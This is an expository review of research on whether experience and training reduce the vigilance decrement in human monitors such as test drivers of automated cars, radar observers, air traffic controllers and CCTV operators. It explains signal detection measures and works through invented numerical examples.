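# Does expertise and training protect professional monitors from vigilance decrement?

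## Sustained attention, its decline, and what experience could change

The vigilance decrement is the decline in how often or how quickly people detect rare events as they keep watching. Psychologists first studied it in radar operators, and test drivers of automated cars now do similar work. They sit in the driving seat on public roads, watch the car and the road, and take over when the car errs. A good car seldom does, and a whole morning may pass without an error. An experienced driver with a clean record seems the natural person to hire. Experience may help that driver keep noticing problems late in a long watch, or it may only help them respond well once they notice a problem, while their attention declines as much as anyone else's.

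Cabrall, Happee and de Winter (2016), in *From Mackworth's clock to the open road*, identify what each level of the US road safety agency's 2013 automation scale requires of the human. Where the car controls both its steering and its speed, the driver must still monitor the road and be available at any moment, without warning. This fairly describes a test driver's duty, however advanced the car is meant to become. The paper also cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automation turns operators into monitors. She thought it "impossible for even a highly motivated human being" to keep watching effectively where very little happens.

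### Mackworth's clock

Bainbridge drew on research that goes back to the Second World War. Observers on long British air patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that these observers missed more blips the longer they watched, despite extensive training and obvious reasons to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he began work in 1943.

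Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for the radar screen. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, which the watcher had to report. Shalev gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour. At either rate, no more than one step in a hundred was a target. People watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

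Detections dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. People who took the break recovered fully. In another version, the watchers also waited for a telephone message, and a single call after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, sharply improved their performance. Mackworth also gave watchers a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone, and told them to expect more signals there. Knowing that the stakes were higher made no difference, at least in that experiment. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, reports that telling people how well they were doing reduced or eliminated the decline. A test driver gets little such feedback. If he misses an error and no harm follows, he may never learn of it unless somebody reviews the recording.

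On the clock test, the loss was about 10 percent after half an hour, with a slower decline over the rest of the two hours, according to the National Academies chapter. The historical review reprints three curves from other laboratories. In one, detections fall from about 85 percent to about 75, and in the other two from around 70 percent to a little over 50. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that the loss for stationary signals was small, quick, and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals brought larger losses, which he attributed to eye fatigue. People in these experiments still detected at least half of the signals, and their losses came early, so "impossible" is too strong a word. Teichner also complained that investigators averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the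 period when performance changes fastest. A study that compares veterans with beginners in half-hour blocks could miss a real difference for the same reason.

It is less clear how much of this applies to driving. Cabrall and colleagues listed 18 features of the classic vigilance task, such as rare signals, no feedback and monotony, and checked 39 experimental driving tasks against them. On average, the driving tasks shared 36 percent of the features, and another 46 percent could not be determined from the published descriptions. Only about a fifth of the descriptions reported how often a signal came. Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what to look for, whereas nobody can fully specify in advance what a driver should look for. Supervising an automated car is probably closer to Mackworth's clock task than ordinary driving is, because it removes the steering and braking that keep a driver busy,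 but that is an inference these experiments did not test.

### Missing an event, or not reporting it

A test driver who takes over less often in the second hour may have become worse at telling a dangerous swerve from a harmless wobble. Or he may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before he grabs the wheel. The hit rate, the share of real targets that the watcher reports, falls in both cases.

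Signal detection theory separates the two by bringing in the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the watcher reports as targets. For a test driver, a false alarm is a needless takeover. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, give a short account of how it works. Every event supplies the watcher with some amount of evidence. Targets supply more on average than harmless events do, but both vary, so the two ranges overlap. The watcher sets a threshold somewhere along the scale and reports whatever exceeds it. The distance between the two averages is the watcher's sensitivity, d′. The position of the threshold is the criterion, c. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

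d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher c means a more reluctant watcher. The formulas assume that both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal width.

Take an invented watcher whose hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The table shows three ways in which that could come about.

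| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later: mostly more reluctant | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| Later: less able to tell events apart | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Later: looking away a quarter of the time | 0.60 | 0.075 | 1.69 | 0.59 |

In the case where the watcher becomes more reluctant to report events, false alarms fall along with hits. Sensitivity falls only slightly, from 2.12 to 2.00, while the criterion rises from 0.22 to 0.75. The change in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate to 0.62, so reluctance accounts for about 18 of the 20 percentage points by which the hit rate fell. When the watcher gets worse at telling events apart, false alarms rise instead.

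In the last row, the watcher is as sharp and as willing to report a signal as he was at the start whenever he looks, but he doesn't look for a quarter of the time. He loses a quarter of his hits and a quarter of his false alarms, so the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed. This may be the most likely failure for someone in a car, who can glance at a phone or daydream.

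Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these patterns real watches produce. That year, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, although hits did not decline in their own experiment. J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that swept steadily and occasionally paused, found that d′ fell. *The vigilance decrement* describes the later debate. Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, concluded in 1977 that the criterion nearly always becomes stricter with time and that this often accounts for the whole loss. In 1979, Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when events came fast and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, across many kinds of task.

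More recent work has partly returned to the earlier view. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe one study that linked the decrement to a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity, and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses.

One problem is that people in vigilance experiments raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that a false alarm rate that starts near zero can barely fall, so a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity look the same. Small changes in the false alarm rate also produce large changes in d′. With the hit rate held constant, d′ is about 0.76 higher at one false alarm per thousand harmless events than at ten per thousand, a difference larger than many of the effects at issue. Teichner considered the problem serious enough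 to leave signal detection measures out of his analysis.

The distinction still matters to an employer because the job partly causes the reluctance. The National Academies chapter says that a watcher's criterion depends on their goals, their expectations, and the consequences they expect from a right or wrong report. It suggests that people may grow stricter during a watch because they learn how rare the signals are. If so, months in a car that rarely makes mistakes could make a test driver slower to intervene, and a manager who complains about needless takeovers would add to the effect. Experience with the car may therefore affect a driver's monitoring differently from experience on the road.

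### Level, slope, and what happens after noticing

Experience could help a monitor in three ways. It could raise the level of performance, averaged over the whole watch. It could flatten the slope, which is how fast performance falls with time on task. Or it could improve the response without improving detection, so that a driver who has noticed a hazard brakes sooner or steers better. Only a flatter slope counts as protection from the vigilance decrement.

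Monitors can perform poorly even when their performance doesn't decline over time. The National Academies chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources of signals, in some cases for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout.

Practice can improve monitors' overall performance by making them more sensitive to signals. At a 1961 symposium, an audience member reported that his watchers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next, and suggested that their criterion had become stricter. Broadbent disagreed. A stricter criterion lowers both rates, so hits can rise while false alarms fall only if watchers have become better at distinguishing signals from non-signals. This improvement between days does not show how quickly performance declines within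 a session.

Noticing a hazard also needs to be measured separately from responding to it, because studies of drivers often time the whole sequence from the hazard's appearance to braking. For example, early in a watch, a novice and an expert might both take 1 second to notice a hazard, after which the novice takes 1.4 seconds to act and the expert 0.8. If both need 2 seconds to notice a hazard an hour later, and still act as quickly once they do, the expert's total rises from 1.8 to 2.8 seconds and the novice's from 2.4 to 3.4. The expert is faster both times, but his vigilance has declined as much as the novice's.

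The same thing can happen with hit rates. These figures are again invented:

| | First 20 minutes | Middle 20 minutes | Last 20 minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| Expert who is merely better | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| Expert with some protection | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The merely better expert outperforms the novice by 20 points in every period, averaging 0.80 over the hour against the novice's 0.60, but he still loses 18 points, just as the novice does. A study that reported only the averages would find a large benefit of expertise without showing whether expertise reduces the decrement.

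What a study has to look for is an interaction between experience and time on task, which means that the effect of time differs between the groups. In its simplest form it is a difference between two differences:

(expert late − expert early) − (novice late − novice early)

For the merely better expert, this difference is zero. For the protected expert, it is −0.05 − (−0.18), or 0.13 in favour of experience. Measuring it requires both experienced and untrained observers. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay declined despite their training and motivation, but without untrained observers on the same patrols, we cannot tell whether training slowed the decline.

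Even a proper interaction can be misleading when one group starts near the top of the scale. If an expert's hit rate falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and a novice's falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the expert loses 2 percentage points and the novice loses 10. But after the z-transformation used to calculate d′, the expert's loss is 0.45 and the novice's is 0.32. If both false-alarm rates held steady, the expert's sensitivity fell by more. An easy test can therefore make experts look resistant to the decrement only because their scores are close to the maximum.

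The opposite mistake is to read a missing interaction as proof that experience makes no difference to the slope. Hit rates are coarse measurements when signals are rare. With Mackworth's 12 signals in 20 minutes, one extra miss lowers a watcher's hit rate for that period by about 8 percentage points. The interaction is also calculated from four averages, one for each group in each period. If the chance errors in those averages are independent and of equal size, the interaction is twice as uncertain as the average difference between experts and novices over the same two periods. A study with a dozen veterans and a dozen beginners may therefore easily show that the veterans are better, but have very little chance of showing whether their performance declines more slowly.

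## Laboratory training: theories and practice experiments

Comparisons of veterans with beginners can mislead, however large the sample, because people who find long watches unbearable may quit, and the veterans who remain may have been better watchers from the start. Training experiments avoid this problem by giving beginners practice at a task and testing whether their performance then declines less during a watch than it did before. The effect practice should have depends on why performance declines, and psychologists still disagree about that.

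### Why watchers decline, and what skill could change

The resource depletion account holds that watching is hard work because every judgement draws on a limited supply of mental resources, which a busy watcher uses faster than it recovers. Practice would slow the decline in performance if it reduced the resources each judgement needs. If it only made judgements more accurate, skilled watchers would do better throughout but decline just as fast. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, object that depletion fits badly with how soon the decline begins and how quickly a short break reverses it.

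Other psychologists blame monotony, arguing that too little happens to hold the watcher's attention, so he works mechanically or daydreams. If they are right, practice could do harm by making the task routine and leaving more room for daydreaming. Grier (2003) tested this idea with a task meant to make people respond mindlessly. Participants pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back when a target appeared, so that pressing became a habit. Performance declined in both this task and the comparison task, and participants reported equally high workload and stress in both. The high workload counts against the monotony theory, because people working mechanically should not feel that they are working hard.

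*Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* also supports the depletion account. In a similar withholding task, people correctly held back on 59 percent of targets in the first block of a demanding version and 50 percent in the fourth. In an easier version, they stayed at around 65 percent. If practice makes a demanding task feel like the easy one, it should reduce this decline.

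But Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, found that extra work could help. Participants watched a simulated air defence display for three hours, on which six slowly moving symbols represented aircraft. Occasionally the letter G on one of them changed to F. Twelve people only had to report which aircraft had changed. Another twelve also had to decide whether it was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Adams concluded from this experiment and a second one that having to make a decision eliminated the decline.

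Hemmerich and colleagues describe a way to reconcile such findings, in which performance may hold up best under a moderate load and decline when the load is too heavy or too light. One experiment found this pattern, but it does not always replicate. If the pattern is real, the same practice could slow the decline on a hard task by making it manageable and speed it up on an easy task by making it duller. Supervising a car that rarely errs is probably an easy task, at least for most of the day.

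A monitor might also have plenty of capacity left but spend it on something else. According to the resource control account, the mind wanders by default, and people gradually stop exerting the control that keeps them on task. According to the opportunity-cost account, they do so because they unconsciously keep weighing the value of the task against that of whatever else they could be thinking about. Skill alone would not protect anyone from this. A skilled monitor's mind might even wander sooner, since watching takes up less capacity and teaches the monitor nothing new. Experience would help only if it made watching seem more worthwhile, as it might for a driver who has seen a crash.

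Some experiments support the idea that motivation matters. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe work in which greater motivation or interest reduced people's mind wandering, their use of other media and their decline in performance. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports three experiments in which a constant incentive could eliminate the decline. It worked most reliably when people faced a large loss and had already spent ten minutes on the task. Without that earlier session, the results were mixed. Familiarity with a task may therefore help incentives to work, though ten minutes of practice does not make someone an expert. However, Mackworth's watchers did no better when he told them that the stakes were higher.

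According to the expectancy account, monitors report fewer targets over time because their expectations change, not because their ability declines. They usually overestimate how often targets will appear at first, so they report many doubtful events. After seeing few targets, they lower their estimate and report fewer of these events. An experienced monitor who already knows how rare targets are would show little decline, but only because he would start with the strict criterion and low hit rate that a novice ends with.

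Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single account is enough. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, combine several causes by assuming that a watcher is always in one of two states. When he is attentive, he judges the event in front of him. When his attention lapses, he guesses. If λ is the share of events that fall in a lapse, H the hit rate while he is attentive, and g the chance that he guesses "yes", then

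observed hit rate = (1 − λ)H + λg

In one experiment, people saw four three-digit numbers at a time and judged which of two overlapping distributions they came from. Between the first four minutes and the last four, lapses became more common and "yes" guesses rarer, but people also estimated the averages more precisely. These changes partly cancelled out, and the observed response rates changed only modestly. People may have been learning the task while their attention slipped.

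Practice could likewise improve H without affecting λ. Suppose that g is zero and that lapses increase from none of the events to a fifth of them. The hit rate of a novice who catches 70 percent of targets while attentive then drops to 56 percent, and that of an expert who catches 95 percent drops to 76 percent. The expert loses 19 points and the novice 14, because a lapse lowers the expert's chance of catching a target by more. Skill that doesn't reduce lapses therefore makes the slope steeper in percentage points.

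### Practising until detection is automatic

Fisk and Schneider (1981), in *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention*, made the most optimistic claim for training. They argued that the vigilance decrement depends on whether detection takes effort. In two experiments, performance declined significantly when people had to search for targets deliberately, but did not show the usual decline when they could detect them automatically.

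Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, distinguish automatic from controlled processing. Automatic processing is fast, takes little effort, and handles many items at once. Controlled processing is slow and effortful and handles items one at a time, but it requires little or no training. They expected fatigue to harm controlled processing much more, so automatic detection might last through a long watch.

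Detection becomes automatic only with extensive, consistent practice, in which the same stimulus always calls for the same response. Practice is consistent when people always search for digits among letters, but not when the letter K is a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. When people hold several possible targets in mind, each additional target makes them slower to check a display. When the targets kept changing, the delay per additional target was 36.8 milliseconds in the first five days of practice and 36.0 milliseconds in days 26 to 30. When the targets stayed the same, it fell from 28 to 19 milliseconds over 30 days. In a search for words from a given category, consistent practice reduced it from 92 milliseconds to 2.

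The amount of practice required is not enormous. Schneider and colleagues cite experiments in which people listened for a target in one ear or in both. After 4 to 10 hours of consistent practice, they did equally well either way, provided that targets did not arrive in both ears at once. Consistent practice is harder to arrange for test drivers. A child stepping into the road always matters, and years of driving may well teach a driver to notice one automatically. But a test driver must also judge whether the car is already responding, and usually it is. The same sight therefore sometimes requires a takeover but usually requires no action. These conditions are much closer to those in which practice brought little improvement.

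Schneider and colleagues think that nearly every task mixes automatic and controlled processing. Experience might therefore make it automatic for a driver to spot hazards, while judging the car takes as much effort as before. They also warn that automatic processes are hard to modify, so a driver who has learned to spot the typical errors of one software version could be slow to adjust when an update changes them.

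This is compatible with the idea that habit makes people careless, because habit can help or hurt depending on what the person has practised. In Grier's withholding task, people form the habit of pressing the button for ordinary events, which is the wrong response to a target. In the experiments by Fisk and Schneider, people learn to notice the target itself.

### Practice also teaches people how often to expect a target

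Giving trainees many targets is the obvious way to build this kind of skill, but it can steepen the vigilance decrement when targets are rarer in the later task. In 1964, Colquhoun and Baddeley had people practise with targets making up either 18 percent or 2 percent of events, then tested them at one of the same two rates, covering every combination. The decrement was steepest among those who practised at 18 percent and were tested at 2 percent.

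The loss could be large even if the watcher's sensitivity did not change. Suppose a watcher has a d′ of 2.5 and sets his criterion so that he makes about as many reports as there are targets. After practice in which 18 percent of events are targets, he catches 79 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 4.6 percent of harmless events. He then begins a watch in which only 2 percent of events are targets.

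| | Targets caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Reports per target | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: criterion carried over from practice | 16 | 45 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Later: criterion adjusted to the new rate | 11 | 9 | 1.0 | 1.11 |

His hit rate falls from 79 to 56 percent, although he can tell targets from harmless events as well as before. If he had practised at 0.02, he would have started at 56 percent and stayed there.

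*The vigilance decrement* describes a later experiment that is consistent with this. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six disks every two seconds, with one disk slightly larger than the rest on target trials. They varied the share of target trials from 2 to 36 percent. People made more hits and more false alarms when targets were more common. As the session went on, people became stricter about calling something a target, especially where targets were rare, but their average sensitivity (d′) did not change.

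Craig argued in 1978 that much of the decrement reflects inadequate training. He compared the number of reports with the number of real targets in 30 published studies. People tended to make too many reports at first, and the ratio of reports to targets then fell towards one. If a short practice session full of targets led them to expect too many, part of what experimenters record as failing vigilance is people correcting that expectation.

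His argument doesn't cover every case. A watcher who catches 80 percent of targets and raises almost no false alarms is already making fewer reports than there are targets. To match the target rate, he would have to report more as the watch went on, so if his hits fall, something else must be responsible.

Training full of staged hazards could mislead both the trainee and the employer. Suppose test drivers train on a closed track where the car makes a deliberate error every few minutes. They get useful practice at recognising errors and score well, but they also learn to expect errors that often. On public roads, they may intervene too readily at first, then grow steadily more reluctant as nothing happens. Their track scores would overestimate how well they will watch in their third week on the road. Courses that rehearse takeovers carry the same risk, and baggage screeners, who rarely meet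 a real threat, have a similar problem.

One remedy would be to use many targets while trainees learn what an error looks like, then long stretches at a realistic rate to correct their expectations of how often errors occur. In *The Watching*, a MITRE Corporation review, Gawron (2019) lists a more accurate estimate of target frequency among the ways to reduce the decrement, though she considers it difficult to provide in the real world.

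An accurate estimate would not be enough, because a watcher who knows that targets are rare may become very strict. Gawron gives the standard formula for the best threshold, β. This is how many times likelier the evidence must be to come from a target than from a harmless event before the watcher should report it:

β = [P(harmless) / P(target)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

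If correct decisions and errors are all weighted equally, the best β is 4.6 at a prevalence of 0.18 and 49 at 0.02. But if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and correct decisions carry no extra value, the best β at 0.02 falls to 1. A needless takeover wastes a few seconds of testing, while a missed one could kill somebody, so a test driver should intervene on weak evidence no matter how rare he knows the errors are. Watchers who simply match their number of reports to the number of targets do not account for these consequences.

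Gawron also describes the vicious circle hypothesis, in which a watcher who makes fewer reports finds fewer targets, concludes that targets are rarer than they really are, and becomes even stricter about what to report.

### The claim that new operators decline more

Gawron's review appears to offer direct evidence that experience reduces the vigilance decrement. She writes that the decrement in newly trained operators was "much greater than that shown by experienced operators", even though the new operators seemed more motivated and aroused.

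She cites no study for this comparison between new and experienced operators, and doesn't say who the operators were, how long they watched, or what anyone measured. The next sentence credits an explanation to "Boker (1974)", but her reference list contains no Boker, only an unrelated 1974 paper by J. R. Baker on inserting questions into written teaching passages. She may have meant a different Baker, whose 1959 hypothesis about expectancy Adams discusses, but that would account only for the theory and not for the comparison.

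Gawron's explanation contradicts her own formula. She writes that frequent targets in training make trainees conservative, so that they demand a strong signal, but under the formula frequent targets should make them lenient and rare ones should make them strict. She adds that training with fewer targets reduced the decrement in new operators, which agrees with Colquhoun and Baddeley's result. However, their participants differed in the kind of practice they had received, not in years of service. Without a source, the claim should not count as evidence about experience.

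### The same watch, day after day

If people's performance declines only because they are learning how rare targets are, it should stop declining once they have learned this. Adams's repeated-session experiments come close to testing this prediction. Twelve people watched his air defence display for three hours a day on nine consecutive days, rested for a week, and then did a tenth session. A target appeared about once a minute, so each person had been shown roughly 1,800 targets by the end. They still got slower at detecting targets within sessions, and Adams found no reliable change in detection speed from day to day.

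Adams also timed noticing and responding separately. Each watcher kept a hand on a large rest button. Lifting the hand stopped one clock, and pressing the response button 16 inches away stopped another. The hand movement became slower within sessions but faster over the ten days, which he attributed to ordinary learning. Thirty hours of practice did not make the watchers notice targets any sooner.

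Adams repeated the experiment with another twelve people and a display of 36 symbols. Detection took about three times as long, which left more room for improvement. With practice, people got faster until about the seventh day and then levelled off, but on most days they still slowed down as the session went on. Adams reports no test of whether practice reduced this slowing, and with twelve people he would have had little chance of detecting a modest change.

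Each changed letter stayed on Adams's display for 20 seconds, long enough for people to catch practically all of them, so the decline appeared only as slower detection. The slowing was usually less than a second and never more than two over three hours. Adams thought this too small to matter in most systems, though it would matter more in a car, which covers 28 metres in a second at 100 kilometres an hour. Craig set out to explain falling hit rates rather than slower detection, so Adams's results do not refute him, but they make it unlikely that unfamiliarity with the target rate is the whole explanation.

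Another experiment did find that practice reduced the vigilance decrement, though it did not eliminate it. Thirty-six adults in three age groups, from 19 to 80 years old, performed a 30-minute task in each of 20 sessions, with events arriving at either 15 or 40 per minute. Hits increased and false alarms decreased until both had almost levelled off, so people had become better at telling targets from harmless events.

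The effect of event rate suggests how this happened. At first, people caught fewer targets when events came fast. Practice reduced that disadvantage, and removed it in the young adults, as one would expect if each judgement now needed fewer mental resources, which the resource depletion account requires. However, if the practised hit rates had levelled off near the top of the scale, a smaller drop in hits might partly reflect the compression that makes experts look resistant on an easy test. Even so, this is the best experimental evidence that practice itself can offer some protection, though it took ten hours of watching for one fixed kind of target.

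Feedback may help more than repetition. In another of Adams's experiments, three groups of 15 people did four daily sessions. On the first two days, one group heard after every response how their detection time compared with their own best average so far. They were faster than the others on all four days, so the benefit lasted through two days without feedback. People who heard only the number of the symbol that had changed did not benefit. But even in this experiment, training with feedback did not remove the decline within each session.

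*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* also found a change in slope. People did an 18-minute task in ten blocks, with or without periodic feedback. In standardised units, sensitivity fell by 1.09 between the first and last blocks without feedback, and by 0.40 with it. The feedback group also shifted less towards a strict criterion. The difference between the two declines was large, and a study of experience would need to find a similar interaction to show that experience reduces the decrement. But the result shows the effect of feedback while people are receiving it, not a lasting effect of training. A monitor who never learns what he missed doesn't get this feedback, even after years of practice.

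### Whether biology leaves room for skill

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect vigilance is impossible, whatever a person's expertise or motivation. Attention rises and falls several times a second, and activity in the brain networks that support it fluctuates too. The network that is active during mind wandering also helps with memory and creative thinking, so letting attention drift has benefits. Some nerve cells adapt during sustained activity and need time to recover. Since everyone shares these limits, they want employers to design work around them rather than rely on training or willpower.

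Sharpe and Tyndall discuss some apparent exceptions. US Army Rangers and other elite soldiers can stay highly vigilant for longer than usual after intensive training, and experienced Buddhist monks can meditate for long periods with less mind wandering. But they argue that when researchers look closely, they find that even elite performers' attention fluctuates and declines. They think these people have learned to manage their attention well but are still subject to its limits.

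That is a good argument against perfect vigilance, but a monitor can be partly protected from the decrement without being perfect. If attention pulses several times a second, it does so in the first minute as well as the fortieth, so the pulsing may explain why a monitor sometimes misses a target but not why he misses more later. Tiring nerve cells could explain a decline, but that doesn't mean the decline must be equally steep for everyone. If trained soldiers do stay vigilant longer than other people, their performance declines more slowly, even if one calls this better management of attention.

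The practice experiments do not refute Sharpe and Tyndall's general point, since people's performance still declined in the 20-session experiment. Fisk and Schneider's results are harder to reconcile with Sharpe and Tyndall's pessimism about training, although the absence of the usual decline in a laboratory task is far from perfect vigilance. Sharpe and Tyndall have more direct evidence for their claim about expertise from lifeguards, whose detection of drowning swimmers declined as they watched, regardless of experience.

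## Experienced and inexperienced monitors compared on the same watch

Sharpe and Tyndall write that lifeguards declined regardless of experience, which could mean that every group declined or that every group declined equally. Only the second would show that experience gives no protection. Few researchers have compared experienced and inexperienced people on the same watch. In the oldest comparison, air traffic controllers declined in parallel with students. Later comparisons found that some surveillance camera operators and long-serving lifeguards maintained their performance better than beginners, but those results are harder to trust.

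### Controllers and students at a simulated radar screen

In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, Thackray and Touchstone (1982) tested 16 volunteer instructors from the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City, who averaged 11.6 years of experience in the field. For two hours, the instructors watched a screen with 16 simulated aircraft, each labelled with its altitude. Ten times every half hour, one altitude jumped outside the permitted range for up to 60 seconds, and they had to press a button as soon as they noticed. Thackray and Touchstone compared the instructors with 16 college students picked at random from an earlier experiment with the same display.

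The controllers noticed signals sooner than the students (F = 4.43, p < 0.05). F compares the variation between averages with the variation that chance alone would produce, and a value around 1 or below gives no sign of an effect. The p-value means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 20. The controllers also missed fewer signals. Fourteen of the 16 controllers caught all 40, and the other two missed one each. Eight students caught all 40, but five missed between two and four.

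Both groups became slower in the last half hour, with no reliable difference in how much they slowed (F < 1 for the interaction between group and time). More than a decade of work with similar displays seems to have improved the controllers' overall performance without reducing their decline over the watch.

With 16 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect, since even the overall difference in speed was only just significant. The groups also did slightly different tasks. For half of the controllers, a computer corrected each altitude after they reported it, whereas all the students made the correction themselves. The controllers with the computer tended to be slower, but not reliably. Because nearly everyone caught nearly everything, the conclusion rests on detection times, which rose by an amount that Thackray and Touchstone call unimpressive.

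Still, the result fits earlier experiments on this task, in which Thackray and Touchstone found that average detection times rose mainly because very long ones became more common. They attributed these to lapses of attention. Controllers who read the screen faster but lapse as often as students would be quicker on average and still slow down just as much. At the end of the session, the controllers rated themselves as more attentive than the students did, so feeling alert may be a poor guide to whether a monitor is slowing down.

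The signals were also artificial. Thackray and Touchstone told participants that such sudden jumps in altitude would not normally happen on a real radar, and that they used them so that people would scan all the aircraft equally. Controllers therefore couldn't use their knowledge of how traffic behaves to decide where to look, and could rely only on their habit of scanning a screen full of aircraft.

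### Camera operators looking for theft

*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance* (Donald, Donald and Thatcher, 2015) compared 42 people who watched security cameras for a living with 31 students who had never done so, and found that the two groups' performance declined at different rates. Donald's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, describes the same experiment in full.

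Everyone watched 90 minutes of video from a diamond processing plant, where workers swept floors, inspected machines and talked. Eighteen times, six in each half hour, someone did something that might be part of a theft: they picked an object up, kicked it, flicked it with a broom, or swivelled a foot to grind it into the sole of a shoe. Each action took up to two seconds, and viewers had to name it aloud. None of the operators had worked in such a plant.

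Donald classed 29 of the operators as specialists and 13 as generalists, according to the kind of surveillance their employers did. Generalists relied largely on alarms and watched for large movements, such as a person crawling under a fence. Specialists themselves searched the pictures for small, quick movements. The table gives the averages for each half hour.

| | First half hour | Second half hour | Third half hour |
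|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, of 6: novices | 3.10 | 2.10 | 2.48 |
| Targets found, of 6: generalists | 3.46 | 2.15 | 2.38 |
| Targets found, of 6: specialists | 3.52 | 3.17 | 4.14 |
| False alarms: novices | 2.61 | 2.13 | 1.97 |
| False alarms: generalists | 10.00 | 5.77 | 5.08 |
| False alarms: specialists | 5.24 | 3.83 | 4.52 |

Novices and generalists found about a third fewer targets in the second half hour than in the first, and did not reliably recover. The specialists' small drop could easily be chance, and they found more targets in the last half hour than in the second. The change over time differed significantly between the groups (F(4,126) = 2.65, p = 0.04). From the first half hour to the second, the number of targets found fell by 1.00 for novices and 0.35 for specialists, a difference of 0.65 targets, or 11 percentage points.

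The difference in slope is what one would expect if experience protected monitors from vigilance decrement. The groups started at similar levels, between 52 and 59 percent, and no average came near the top or bottom of the scale, so the difference is not the result of a test that was too easy or too hard.

The specialists' improvement in the last half hour is less informative. Participants knew that the video would last 90 minutes and could see a clock on the screen, and Donald suggests that operators may have made a fresh effort as the end approached. If so, the specialists still had some effort in reserve, but this doesn't show that they could have kept going without an end in sight. The fall from the first half hour to the second is the better measure of how fast performance declined.

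The specialists' advantage may also have come partly from a greater readiness to report. They averaged 13.5 false alarms each over the whole video, about twice the novices' 6.7. When Donald combined targets found and false alarms into one accuracy score, specialists and novices scored almost the same, and no group's accuracy changed reliably over time. The generalists' false alarms nearly halved as their detections fell, so they seem to have become stricter about what to report. Nobody can calculate d′ from these figures to settle the matter, because a continuous video has no countable set of harmless events on which to base a false alarm rate.

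Everyone also saw the targets in the same order. Donald used two small pilot studies to try to balance the half hours for difficulty, but by her ratings the second contained four hard targets and the other two three each. This imbalance explains little of the decline. If novices had found easy and hard targets at their own average rates throughout, they would have found about 0.2 fewer targets in the second half hour than in the first, but they actually found 1.0 fewer. Her ratings were rough, however, and she estimated the difficulty of two targets herself.

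### What set the specialists apart

Specialists had worked in surveillance for an average of 5.9 years, compared with 2.8 for generalists. All but one of the 29 specialists had been trained in surveillance skills, compared with 8 of the 13 generalists. The specialists also did better on a test of scanning and attention, and people who scored well on that test tended to find more targets in the video. The specialists may therefore simply have been better watchers to begin with. Aptitude explains less of the difference between specialists and students, because the students averaged 47.7 on the test's combined score and the operators as a whole about 45.1.

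In interviews afterwards, some specialists said they looked for suspicious behaviour, guessed what the worker might do next, and watched to see whether they were right. One explained, "You keep looking because you think something will happen." Novices and generalists made no comments like this. All the novices disliked the task, and some called it "torture" or "terrible". Two thirds of the specialists who watched the video without added images spoke of it positively.

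Their approach could slow the decline. Someone who is testing guesses about each worker has something to do in the long stretches between thefts, because what he sees then still bears on those guesses. This fits the idea that experience helps when it makes watching seem worthwhile. But the interviews took place after the video, so people may have enjoyed watching more because they had noticed more thefts.

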